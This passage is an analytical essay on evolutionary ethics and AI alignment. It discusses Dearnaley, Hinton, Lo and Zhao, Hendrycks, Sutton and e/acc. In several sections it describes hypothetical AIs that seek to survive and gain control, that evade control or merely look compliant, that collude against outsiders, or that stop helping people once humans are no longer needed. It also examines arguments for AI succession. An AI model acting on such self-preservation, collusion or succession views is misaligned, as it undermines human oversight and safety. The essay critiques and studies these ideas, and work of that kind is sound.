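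The contraception example shows that people can act in ways that limit the spread of their genes, but not that they should. Calling a gene "selfish" means only that it spreads by promoting its own copies, which it can do by making a mother love her baby. Dawkins later admitted that "born selfish" was misleading. Someone who takes his advice has to decide which inherited feelings to resist. Whether a feeling helps genes spread doesn't settle this, because both the mother's love and the langur's killing do.

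### Reasoning about what evolution supplied

FitzPatrick thinks people can make that decision by reasoning. Natural selection did not equip anyone specifically for quantum field theory or twelve-tone music, but people learned to do both by developing standards suited to each subject. He argues that they can do the same in ethics. Someone who learns that evolution disposes her to favour her own group can decide that the favouritism is unjustified and try to treat outsiders better.

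He applies this to Darwin's bees. Unreflective bees might well speak of a sacred duty to kill their brothers. But bees intelligent enough to have a conscience could also ask whether they had good reason to follow their instincts, and some might decide they did not. This develops the point behind Sidgwick's remark that a superior bee would hope for a milder solution.

FitzPatrick makes a similar objection to both Joyce and Street. Suppose a woman believes that human trafficking is wrong because it causes terrible suffering and violates its victims' rights. If these things do make it wrong, she believes it because she has recognised why it is wrong. Joyce assumes that we can explain her belief completely without appealing to any moral truth, and Street assumes that selection has contaminated the judgments she reasons with. FitzPatrick replies that nobody would accept these assumptions unless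 they already doubted that people can recognise moral truths. Some people believe that they should give away most of their money to distant strangers, or that humanity should stop having children, and it's hard to see how selection could have distorted anyone's reasoning towards these conclusions.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gives some reason to doubt that reasoning plays a large part in moral judgment. He argued in 2001 that people usually judge from a gut feeling and invent the reasons afterwards. In one study, people condemned harmless acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, and their emotions predicted their judgments better than their beliefs about harm did. FitzPatrick answers that they may have thought using the flag that way was disrespectful, which is a reason even if nobody gets hurt. He accepts that prejudice and disgust explain some moral beliefs, such as the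 condemnation of interracial marriage, for which the arguments have repeatedly failed. Haidt allows that people sometimes reason their way to a moral judgment, but he thinks this is rare.

Biologists who try to explain morality away also have to trust their own reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* observes that Wilson treated moral and religious reflection as a product of genetic programming but exempted his own arguments about it.

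This is a good defence against debunking, but it does not prove that there are moral truths. Mathematicians can check a proof and usually end up agreeing, while people who have reasoned carefully about abortion or eating meat still disagree. FitzPatrick accepts that realism and its rivals all remain possible. He has a stronger case for the narrower claim that a moral belief's evolutionary history does not settle whether it is true.

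### Sterelny and Fraser: morality and ancient astronomy

Street had rejected the idea that selection favoured true moral beliefs. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to this idea fail. In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) explain in detail how it could be right. They think moral truths are facts about cooperation. Some sets of rules let a group cooperate profitably for a long time, because they are fair enough to give nearly everyone a reason to keep taking part. On their view, a moral rule is true if it belongs to one of the best of these sets, whatever anyone thinks of it.

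This gives selection something to track. People who could tell who was fair and trustworthy chose better partners, and others chose them as partners in turn. Sterelny and Fraser also suggest three ways in which people could learn the true rules:

- A child who shares her food sees that it pleases her friend, enjoys this herself, and becomes readier to learn rules about sharing.
- In a mixed society, people can see how life goes for neighbours who live by different rules.
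- Groups whose rules keep the peace tend to do better than groups whose rules do not, so their rules spread.

Sterelny and Fraser compare moral beliefs to ancient astronomy. Early astronomers were badly wrong about what the stars were, but they knew the movements of the sky well enough to navigate and keep track of the seasons. Belief in witches, by contrast, was useless even to the people who burned them, since the burnings did not protect crops. Sterelny and Fraser think morality is more like astronomy, in that it contains some truth, mixed with superstition and rules that serve the powerful. They add that moral rules often exist just to coordinate behaviour or mark who belongs to a group, and that people then have a reason to follow them even if they are false. In a society where men may not talk to women, a man who ignores the rule will be in trouble, even though the rule makes cooperation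 harder.

Ruse said that people would stop being moral if they understood what morality is for. Sterelny and Fraser disagree, and ordinary experience supports them. Parents ask "What if everyone did that?" to explain what a rule is for, and this does not usually make children less honest.

Their theory is vulnerable where cooperation and decency conflict. They suggest that people reject cruelty partly because it undermines cooperation, and that people would probably have felt differently about cruel punishment if cooperation had required widespread support for it. On their account, a rule allowing such punishment might then have been true. Many people would say instead that cooperation in that world required something terrible. Rules that work well inside a group may also do nothing for the people it raids.

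*Morality and Evolution 2* raises the more basic objection that facts about cooperation tell people how to live together if they want to, and it is unclear what makes such facts moral. Sterelny and Fraser accept that morality is, on their view, a kind of prudence. They add that evolution and upbringing have made most people care about moral rules even when breaking one would pay, and that if there is objective moral authority, it is this commitment. But a thief who lacks the commitment has only prudence to restrain him, and that may not be enough if he is unlikely to be caught.

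## Evolved moral intuitions as a definition of human values for AI

Philosophers can leave the source of morality's authority undecided, but a company that trains an AI system has to choose the values or instructions the system is meant to act on. These are called its alignment target. Many AI researchers want the target to be "human values", which they then have to define. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, point out that some humans are sadists, and that humanity's moral record gives little reason to expect good results from copying its preferences.

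A definition of human values matters most for value learning, in which designers build a roughly benevolent AI and let it find out what people value. The AI would need a definition of what to study. The best-known proposal is "coherent extrapolated volition", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. It would then act on whatever those wishes converged on, though nobody knows whether they would converge.

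### Dearnaley's proposal

In late 2025, Roger Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposed defining human values as the preferences about outcomes that evolution gave humans as a social animal. In his account, these include a liking for flowers, seashores and temperatures around 75°F, as well as for honesty and freedom. Some serve the individual, such as the wish to have all the money in the town's bank vaults. Others are compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that nearly all of that money belongs to somebody else.

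These intuitions rank only some outcomes against each other. Suppose an AI could kill everyone (K), run a society that puts individual freedom first (F), or run one that puts group cohesion first (C). Nearly everybody ranks F and C above K, but people disagree about whether F or C is better, so their shared intuitions give only a partial ordering. A utility function gives every outcome a number and so ranks them all. Of the six possible rankings without ties, two fit the shared intuitions (F-C-K and C-F-K), and Dearnaley would accept an AI with either. This is sensible, because a definition that chose between F and C would misdescribe what people share, but it leaves the AI without guidance on much of what people argue about.

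Dearnaley also wants a theory of when people are wrong about what they value, and thinks evolutionary psychology, the study of how selection shaped the mind, can provide one. His example is the taste for sugar and fat, which now leads to diabetes and heart attacks. He expects an AI to consider whether it should respect such tastes, follow the values people would have if they had evolved perfectly for present conditions, or invent a better version of the weight-loss drug Ozempic. He says evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer this. For serious cases he uses something like Yudkowsky's proposal, asking what people would want if they knew more and were also somewhat "more evolved".

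The sugar example is persuasive because people who like sugar also want to live, which has little to do with fitness. A man wants to avoid a heart attack at seventy even though it would reduce his number of descendants little or not at all. Contraception lowers fitness far more than sugar does, and people who had evolved perfectly for a world with contraception would probably dislike it. But an AI that treated a couple's use of contraception as an error would not be helping them. To recognise a mistake, the AI has to know what people want on reflection, and evolutionary psychology can at most explain why people make the mistake.

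Dearnaley admits that much of the field still consists of "plausible just-so-hypotheses", which is close to what Gould and Lewontin said of sociobiology. He offers the field as a starting point for the AIs' research rather than a finished list of values.

### Two reasons for using evolved values

Dearnaley says he is not deriving a moral "ought". When he writes that people "should" do something, he usually means that humans tend to judge as if they should. Elsewhere he means that it would raise their fitness, or that an engineer's customers would be happier. Most of his proposal is consistent with this disclaimer, because one can define "human values" without claiming that anyone ought to act on them, just as one can define "French law" without claiming that anyone ought to obey it. But someone who builds an AI to act on these values needs a reason to choose them, and there are two quite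 different reasons.

One reason to define human values for AI by evolved moral intuitions is that people hold these values now. The bridge premise is that a powerful machine should serve the people it affects. Someone could dispute this premise, perhaps on behalf of animals, but it doesn't depend on evolution and would be just as strong if everyone had recently learned their values from the media.

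The other reason is that the values helped our ancestors survive. This is the old argument, and T. H. Huxley's reply that the thief follows nature just as much as the philanthropist is still a good answer to it.

Suppose biologists proved that the love of music was a by-product that never helped anyone survive. An AI built for the first reason should still care whether people have music, but one built for the second would have no reason to.

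Dearnaley relies mainly on the first reason. He compares an AI to a beaver's dam, which serves the beavers that built it, and notes that engineers already assume a product should serve people. But he counts only evolved adaptations as human values, and people now value more than that. Darwin, for example, thought that sympathy for people of all nations came late, through reason and teaching. Dearnaley can include some of these wider values because he also counts the ability to reflect on our instincts and override them as an adaptation.

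### Whether AIs should have moral weight

The second reason comes in when Dearnaley discusses how people should treat AIs. To give an AI moral weight is to count its interests for their own sake. He argues against this roughly as follows:

1. Feelings such as fairness evolved to help people deal with other evolved creatures, which have drives of their own that nobody can redesign.
2. People construct AIs, so they can in principle make them care only about human well-being.
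3. Someone who feels bound to be fair to an AI is therefore applying a strategy to the wrong kind of thing, which is "maladaptive".
4. If the AI is very capable, the mistake could lead to human extinction, because people might give rights and power to a system that was not fully aligned.
5. So people should not give AIs moral weight.

He would give moral weight to a human mind copied into a computer, since evolution produced it, and to silicon creatures bred in the physical world. On his account, an AI's moral weight doesn't depend on whether it is conscious or can suffer. He accepts that an aligned AI would resemble the talking cow in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which wants to be eaten and says so.

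Dearnaley expects philosophers to object to the last step, and replies that he is giving only "prudential advice". It is sound as advice about power, since anyone who wants humanity to survive has reason to be careful about giving legal rights to an AI whose aims they cannot check. But this doesn't establish that the AI has no moral weight. A zookeeper locks up a tiger because it is dangerous, but torturing the tiger would still be wrong because it can suffer. Dearnaley sets aside the question of whether an AI can suffer.

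Calling a feeling maladaptive also doesn't settle whether its object matters morally. Generosity to children in Darfur may be maladaptive too, but nobody infers that the children don't matter. Dearnaley could reply that the children evolved and so belong in the right category. But he defines that category as the creatures our ancestors benefited from treating fairly, and this definition has moral force only if he accepts the old bridge premise that survival value confers moral authority.

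Dearnaley's prudential advice also depends on how capable AIs are relative to humans. He says that AIs much weaker than humans cannot hurt us. If AIs become about as capable as humans and nobody can align them, he thinks it may be sensible to respect the rights they think they want. If they become much more capable, he thinks no alliance with them is safe. So an AI would have a claim to good treatment only if it were hard to control but not much more capable than humans. This could be a reasonable negotiating strategy, but it is an odd account of what people owe others.

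Dearnaley predicts that humans who had evolved alongside well-aligned AIs would feel no duty towards them. He may be right, but Darwin's bee-people would feel no qualms about killing their brothers, so the lack of such a feeling doesn't show that there is no duty. Dearnaley also acknowledges that present-day humans find it natural to treat AIs as if they were people. By his own definition, that tendency is arguably a human value, but he rejects it because it threatens survival.

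### Cooperation in sixty societies

Dearnaley's definition assumes that people share a core of moral intuitions. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) provides some of the best evidence for this. It tests a theory called morality-as-cooperation, which holds that moral rules solve recurring problems of living together, and that evolution supplied some of these rules and people invented others.

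Respect for property is a simple example. Suppose two foragers keep finding the same basket of fruit, which is worth 4 to each. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the fruit or suffering an injury worth −10, so each loses 3 on average ((4 − 10)/2). If they agree that whoever arrives first keeps the fruit, and each arrives first half the time, each gains 2 on average. Both do better under the rule, even though one of them goes without each time.

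The theory predicts that seven kinds of cooperative behaviour will count as morally good everywhere. To test this, Curry and colleagues studied 60 societies from six regions, using an archive of anthropologists' reports. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained observer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The team extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two members of the team read them all, and a third reader who did not know the hypothesis checked the 1,426 that seemed relevant.

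| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval (of 60) | Examples that counted |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | Not stealing, at least from one's own group |
| Helping kin | 47 | Caring for a frail relative, favouring one's family |
| Helping the group | 44 | Working together, going to war to defend the group |
| Reciprocating | 43 | Returning a favour, seeking revenge |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | Obeying people of higher rank |
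| Being brave | 32 | Withstanding pain, courage in battle |
| Dividing a disputed resource | 9 | Sharing the spoils of joint work without favouritism |

Of 962 moral judgements in the paragraphs, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid.

The method made favourable results more likely, for example by counting the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Even so, the result is strong evidence that few societies despise people who help their kin. It is weaker evidence that every society holds all seven values, because the average society showed only 4.4 of them. Curry and colleagues attribute many of the gaps to thin records, and they found more of the values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive.

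The study therefore supports the claim that people hold these values, but it can't show that cooperation is right, because nearly everyone can be wrong, as they once were in believing that the sun went round the earth. The study also gives an AI little help when the values conflict. A father who hires his son over a better candidate is loyal to his kin but unfair, and both loyalty to kin and fairness are good according to the study. Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies settle such conflicts, but an AI that screens job applicants would regularly have to settle them.

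People can even disagree about what a single value requires. In comments printed with Curry and colleagues' paper, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more thought it fairer to divide the earnings according to work, while the other preferred equal shares. Another psychologist, Paul Bloom, objected that morality covers more than cooperation, including how people treat the dead. Curry and colleagues replied that disposing of corpses is a matter of public health. But that doesn't explain why a family would be upset if a hospital lost a grandmother's ashes, since they wouldn't be worried about infection.

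If moral rules solve problems of cooperation, an AI might work them out without anyone defining human values for it, but this may not protect us. In the example of the two foragers, the rule about the fruit benefits both only because either could injure the other. A forager who could neither lose nor get hurt would gain 4 by taking the fruit every time and only 2 by keeping the rule. A sufficiently capable AI might be in the same position.

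### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, started from this inequality of power. Fortune (2025) reported that he argued tech companies should give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would treat humans as its babies. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* reports that he expected clever AI agents to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control. He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* quotes a conversation in which he said evolution had put "a huge amount of work" into giving the baby this control, so that it would survive.

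Hinton wants people to survive, and he uses mothers as evidence that a more intelligent being can care for a less intelligent one, much as an early aircraft designer might have pointed to birds as evidence that flight was possible. He is not claiming that maternal care is good because it evolved, so Moore's objection to deriving goodness from evolution does not apply. But kin selection, which made mothers devoted, cannot do the same for an AI, so its designers would have to produce the devotion in some other way.

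Devotion can also be bad for the person who receives it. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's worry that powerful AI might spoil people and leave them passive. Good care, on this view, helps people become able to care for others. It also forms their values, so human values are not fixed objects that an AI could find and copy.

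Hinton has kept to the proposal. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying in September 2026 that present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal people give them. He returned to the idea on 20 October at the Starmus festival in Tenerife. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) describes his alternative to an obedient assistant as something like a mother programmed to look after a helpless baby. In 2025 he had said that most caring AIs would not want to lose their maternal instinct, because they would not want us to die. But in Tenerife, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), he questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would last in a system able to rewrite its own code.

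When an interviewer asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered, "Not really." Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, quotes this and describes a small experiment in which the AI starts as the child. In a simulated world, a "mother" network trains a "child" network to look after people who get thirsty. The child can bring them water, which may be poisoned, or earn a reward by doing a task of its own. It learns to score each action from 0 to 1 according to the worst harm the action would make unavoidable. Leaving someone thirsty scores 0.2 and poisoning someone scores 0. If any available action scores at least 0.5, a veto rules out all actions that score below 0.5.

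The veto matters because a large reward could outweigh a softer rule. Suppose the score only multiplied the reward, and bringing water earned 3 while the child's own task earned 100. Ignoring a thirsty person would then be worth 20 (0.2 × 100) and helping would be worth 3. With the veto, the size of the reward makes no difference. Balogh reports that the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

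The experiment works under conditions that Hinton's AIs might not meet. Balogh fixed the list of harms in advance, did not let the child change it, and has not shown in general whether a child that could remove the mechanism would choose to keep it. The list is also not derived from the evolution of mothers, since poisoning, for example, is on it because poison hurts people.

### Outsiders and the old

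A reader of Dearnaley's post objected that values taken from evolutionary psychology are likely to be tribal, and that treating everyone alike is "a late and strange development". Dearnaley answered that fairness covers every member of a society, and that world trade has made humanity one society, including, to some extent, our dogs and cats. But people can trade with foreigners without caring about them equally, and in their 60-society study, Curry and colleagues counted siding with one's own group as a form of cooperation. In their reply to comments on the study, they predict that people will regard some harm in conflicts between groups as morally neutral.

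This is a problem for both reasons for choosing evolved values, because people still favor their own groups. But a designer who starts from what people value now can also consider that many of them believe in equal rights and are ashamed of their prejudices. If the standard is past usefulness, that shame matters only if it was useful too.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, give the example of some societies, chronically short of food, that abandoned or killed their old people to save resources for those more likely to keep the group alive. These societies considered the practice necessary and even virtuous. The paper calls it adaptive but offers no measurements. Dewey's imaginary tribal leader, however, had argued that caring for the old made a tribe stronger.

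Suppose they are right, and an AI is running a hospital during a severe shortage. If its target is whatever helped our ancestors to survive, it has a reason to let the old patients die first. Most of the patients and their families would be horrified, so an AI whose target is what people now value has a reason not to. Dearnaley's definition could support either choice. He told a commenter that human values might include conditional adaptations, such as caring more about cohesion if one grew up in a society in danger. A readiness to abandon the old when food runs out could be another. His appeal to reflection might exclude it, but the evolutionary part of his definition does not.

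Sornette and colleagues conclude more broadly that AI cannot be aligned to any fixed morality, because moral codes change with conditions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, democracies that had prized privacy and freedom of movement began to treat contact tracing and lockdowns as responsible. This is a good reason not to bind an AI permanently to the values of a single year. But some of the change came from new facts about infection rather than new values, and a person who cares about both liberty and health may weigh them differently in an epidemic.

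Sornette and colleagues do keep a minimum requirement to limit suffering and sustain a viable society. These two aims conflict in the case of the old people, whose suffering was supposed to sustain the group, and they do not explain which should take priority. They come close to putting survival first when they write that banning starving lionesses from eating their cubs would bring "extinction" instead of "moral improvement". The example is also awkward for anyone who takes mothers as a model for AI.

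### When debunking reaches the target

Joyce and Street argued that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs without tracking independent moral truths. Dale and Saad examine what such arguments would mean for AI. If the most ambitious of them succeeded, nobody could make even a reasonable guess about which values were correct, so nobody could know which values to align an AI with. A weaker argument, or even an unsound one, could still make a careful engineer less confident in the values she was about to use.

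A designer might try to avoid this by aiming only at what people prefer, since people have their preferences whatever the origin. Dale and Saad reply that people may also prefer an AI to consider the best evidence, including evidence about where their values came from. A man who learned that his distrust of foreigners was left over from tribal warfare might not want an AI to act on it. This is reasonable, but it leaves the choice with him. If he learned where his partiality to his own daughter came from and still wanted her to come first, an AI that served his considered preferences would have no reason to overrule him.

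The treatment of AIs illustrates how much depends on which argument a designer accepts. Dale and Saad imagine that humans are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors. They think this could debunk a decision to ignore digital minds' preferences. Dearnaley starts from a similar history and concludes that such minds should have no moral weight. Both sides could accept all of this history, so it cannot settle whether digital minds should have moral weight.

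An AI might also come across a debunking argument on its own. Dale and Saad warn that a system that never encountered such arguments in training could change its values when it encountered them after deployment. They doubt that designers could hide the arguments from a capable AI with internet access. Training it to accept them all would be worse, since some are bad and the AI might give up a value it ought to keep, such as the importance of friends and family.

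They suggest a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which acts only when most or all of them agree. To test this, they propose training one copy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, as a utilitarian, a second as a believer in strict moral duties and a third as a defender of common sense. The experimenters would show all three fabricated evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how humans evolved. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist. One vote against would block the proposal.

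If each member had a one in ten chance of falling for the argument, and their mistakes were independent, all three would fall for it once in a thousand trials (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10). But three copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the real risk could be much closer to one in ten. Dale and Saad also acknowledge that the scheme assumes doing nothing is fairly safe, which is not true for an AI driving on a motorway.

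## Selection and cooperation among AI systems as a source of their values

Designers who can't decide which values to give an AI might hope that AIs will develop decent ones by themselves. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested in "Darwin among the Machines" that machines would treat us kindly because their existence would depend on ours. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, quote Butler and argue that AI models increasingly meet the conditions for natural selection, because developers make many copies of successful models, training introduces variation, and models compete for computing power and money. A model that behaves in ways that lead people to run more copies of it will become more common, whether or not it intends to.

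Some writers expect this process to make AIs cooperative. Others think it will produce minds that ought to take our place.

### Convergent evolution

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, suggests that different kinds of intelligent social beings could arrive at the same moral norms, since they all have to cooperate and some norms are stable ways of doing so. Similarly, sharks and dolphins are only distantly related, but both have streamlined bodies because both swim fast. Her example of such a norm is a rule against killing members of one's own group, because groups without one tend to die out. AIs might inherit these norms from human writing and from their training, or adopt them later because it was rational to do so. She adds that they must live among agents with whom "cooperation remains mutually beneficial".

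The rule in Sekatskaya's example protects only members of the group. AIs that never harmed one another might still treat people as people treat cattle. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that AI agents had coordinated against an outside system. The report illustrates cooperation that harms outsiders, but it is not evidence about selection. Sekatskaya notes that humans have extended their moral concern from the tribe to humanity and to animals, so AIs might extend theirs to us. But many people did so by reasoning about what outsiders suffer, and often gained nothing by it.

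She also considers the harder objection that an AI that controlled its own servers could delete its moral sense once it no longer needed humans. She answers by imagining a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them. Selection probably gave us that care, but people who have it would refuse the pill even for a reward. In the same way, an AI that wholeheartedly identified with its values would keep them. She thinks this can happen only if people let AIs develop their own characters and accept them as agents, because an AI will treat values imposed by threats as obstacles.

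This explains well why someone keeps the values she already has. But a mother refuses the pill because she loves her baby, not because such love helped her ancestors survive. An AI that cared only about copying itself would, for the same reason, refuse a pill that made it kind. By this argument, an AI would keep whatever values it has when it gains control of itself, so something else has to make those values good.

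### When helping pays

How long cooperation stays mutually beneficial depends on what each side can offer. Suppose a person and an AI deal with each other repeatedly. In each round, each can help the other, giving up *c* to provide a benefit worth *b*. If either refuses, the other never helps again. After each round, the chance of another is always *w*, so there are 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average.

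An AI that always helps gains *b* − *c* in each round. One that accepts help and gives none gains *b* once and nothing afterwards. Helping is therefore at least as good if

(*b* − *c*) / (1 − *w*) ≥ *b*

which simplifies to *w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

If the AI loses 1 unit by helping and gains 3 from human help, mutual help can be sustained with only a one-third chance of another round. If human help is worth only 1.05, the chance must be about 95 per cent (1/1.05), which means an average of 21 rounds instead of one and a half. If human help is worth less than 1, the AI loses in every round of mutual help, and no amount of repetition can sustain it.

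Even when the condition holds, cooperation may never start. Mutual refusal to help is also stable, because neither party gains by helping one that gives nothing back.

AIs depend heavily on people today, because people make their chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres. They will need us less if robots take over this work. An AI that helped us only because it benefited would then stop, although nothing about us would have changed except our usefulness. If the norm of helping others got its authority from its survival value, the AI would be doing nothing wrong. Most people think that a patient who can never do anything for her nurse in return still has a claim to care, and a theory that bases morality on survival value cannot explain why.

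### The argument that selection favours selfish AIs

The best-known argument against expecting selection to produce kind AIs is in Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (March 2023). Hendrycks argued that selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, and that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic to others. The most successful AIs might therefore pursue their own interests "with little regard for humans".

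*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a longer work published in June 2023, explained that AIs are selfish in this sense if they have traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans, even without malice. An AI that automates a task and puts people out of work has behaved selfishly, even if it has no idea what a human is. A power loom would also count as selfish under this definition. Such a broad definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfish AIs, but harder to infer that the result will be catastrophic.

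Species help other species when they get something in return. Bees carry pollen between flowers and get nectar from them. Hendrycks's general point is consistent with this, and the repeated game shows what could happen if AIs stopped needing what we provide. Much like T. H. Huxley, he treats the behaviour that selection favours as a danger, so he does not use the bridge premise.

### A model of humans and AIs evolving together

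Lo and Zhao studied when selection would favour AIs that benefit humans. Their model contains competing lineages of AI, such as families of models that share underlying software. In each training cycle, a copy either uses a fraction *c* of its resources to provide a service to humans, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or uses all its resources to produce more copies.

Making humanity richer or more numerous does not by itself give an AI lineage an advantage, because the benefits also reach rival lineages that contributed nothing. Helping gives a lineage an advantage only if people favour the copies that helped them, for example by repairing those copies first after a failure. Copies in the same lineage share software and data centres, so one failure can disable them all. If AIs cannot repair themselves and people restore only the helpful copies, a lineage that never helps will disappear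 at the first such failure. If some of a lineage's copies help people, the lineage grows a little more slowly in normal times but survives.

In the simplest case, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when its share of helpful behaviour is *p*/*c*, where *p* is the chance of a failure in each cycle. If *p* is 0.02 and *c* is 0.10, the share is 20 per cent. This assumes that people always know which copies helped. Under Lo and Zhao's formula, the share falls to about 8 per cent if people judge correctly nine times in ten, and to zero if their accuracy is below about 85 per cent. The share is also zero once a lineage can repair itself about a fifth as well as humans can, however well people judge.

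People can also reward helpful copies in normal times. Selection then favours complete alignment if *r* × *B* ≥ *c*, where *B* is the reward as a fraction of what a copy normally produces. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, but their *r* measures how accurately people direct the reward, not genetic relatedness. If people reward 90 per cent of helpful copies and 10 per cent of the others, *r* is 0.8. A reward of 12.5 per cent is then enough to cover a cost of 10 per cent.

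However, if careful judging makes AIs better for everyone, people who leave the judging to others get the same benefit without the effort. Lo and Zhao treat willingness to judge as a heritable human trait and find that selection eliminates it under these conditions. Such selection among humans is too slow to matter much, since they estimate that AIs go through 25 to 120 training cycles in a human generation. But companies could be tempted to leave the testing to others within a year, and a government might have to pay for it, as it does for other public goods.

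Lo and Zhao find that weak penalties do not deter AIs from serving themselves, while very strong ones can favour AIs that merely look compliant or evade control. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, Mattsson (2025) modelled training by human feedback and found that it produced aligned behaviour under ideal conditions, but that biased judges rewarded misalignment.

Partial alignment may not be enough to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AIs harm the human population, and that the harm grows with the ratio of AIs to people. In one simulation, people needed more than 32 per cent of AI behaviour to be helpful, but the share started lower. Lo and Zhao ran it 1,000 times, varying only the timing of failures, and humans won within ten generations in 52 per cent of the runs. Early failures helped people by slowing the AIs' growth. The runs show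 that luck could decide the outcome, but the 52 per cent is not a forecast, because it depends on the numbers Lo and Zhao chose.

The helpful AIs in this model do not have to care about anyone or understand what a norm is. Lo and Zhao explain when helpful behavior would spread, and they assume that human survival is valuable.

### Changing what selection rewards

Waldner (2025), in *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, proposes changing what selection rewards, because it may favour the wrong behaviour. Waldner expects AIs that run on servers to cooperate at first, since acting in the physical world through humans takes the fewest resources. Independence becomes a realistic option when they can get almost all the energy, computing power and transport they need without humans, and when it benefits them more than cooperation.

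Institutions would then have to make up the difference. If an independent lineage gains 10 and a cooperative one gains 7, taxes on the first and subsidies for the second must total more than 3. Waldner expects the gap to widen as AIs become more capable, and so also wants to improve human abilities. The taxes would resemble a carbon tax, with higher charges for actions further from an agreed moral standard. Waldner admits that nobody yet has a reliable way to build such a standard into AI systems, and that enforcement would be fragile.

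Like T. H. Huxley's gardener, people would have to bring their own standard, because they need one in order to decide what to tax.

### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by rewards, thinks people should welcome AI as a successor. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that he is trying to build an AI that learns in real time. In a September 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued as follows:

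1. Humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, and no organisation that can impose one.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. One can accept this conclusion without welcoming it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who also expected AI to rule over humanity but said, "It's not my preferred outcome".

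Sutton told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the universe had gone from dust to stars, then planets, then life, and was now producing designed beings, a transition he wants people to be proud of. Julian Huxley had also placed humanity within a history of the universe, but Sutton expects intelligence rather than humanity to carry that history forward. Sutton also thinks AIs may come from design instead of replication, in which case natural selection might do little to shape them.

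He has kept to this view. In his talk *The future of AI* on 10 February 2026, Sutton (2026) suggested seeing AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step". He said that if it is, people should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. He had said almost the same in Shanghai in September 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). His bridge premise is that we should embrace the next step in the universe's development if it is inevitable.

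Everyone's death is inevitable, but we don't usually think people should take pride in it or hurry it along. Sutton also accepts that succession could turn out well or badly. Either outcome would be the next step, so calling succession the next step doesn't help us decide which one to work for. Patel pointed out that we would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis, even though they would be human.

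Sutton has better arguments that do not depend on claims about the universe. He thinks humanity's record is poor, and that having been here first does not entitle us to control the future for ever. He also points out that parents accept that their children will have values that seem strange to them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his suggestion that in some contexts we should regard AIs as citizens rather than tools, though he would not give self-driving cars that freedom. He thinks AIs and humans could cooperate peacefully even when their goals differ, as people already do.

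These are good reasons to take AIs' interests seriously if they have any. They do not show that AIs should replace us, because new citizens share a country with the people already living there, and parents can be proud of a grown-up daughter without owing her their house. Sutton says that change should be voluntary, not imposed. If he means this as a requirement, succession would need the consent of the people it displaced, even if it were inevitable. His hope for cooperation is also hard to reconcile with his fourth step, since the repeated game suggests that AIs might stop cooperating once people had too little to offer.

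### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to speed up the development of AI and other technology. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, set out its principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He argued that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy (energy able to do work) and turn it into entropy. Life and intelligence are good at this, so e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, with "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

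Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes Verdon's boast, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." Manifold's July 2026 interview, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, still covered the physics.

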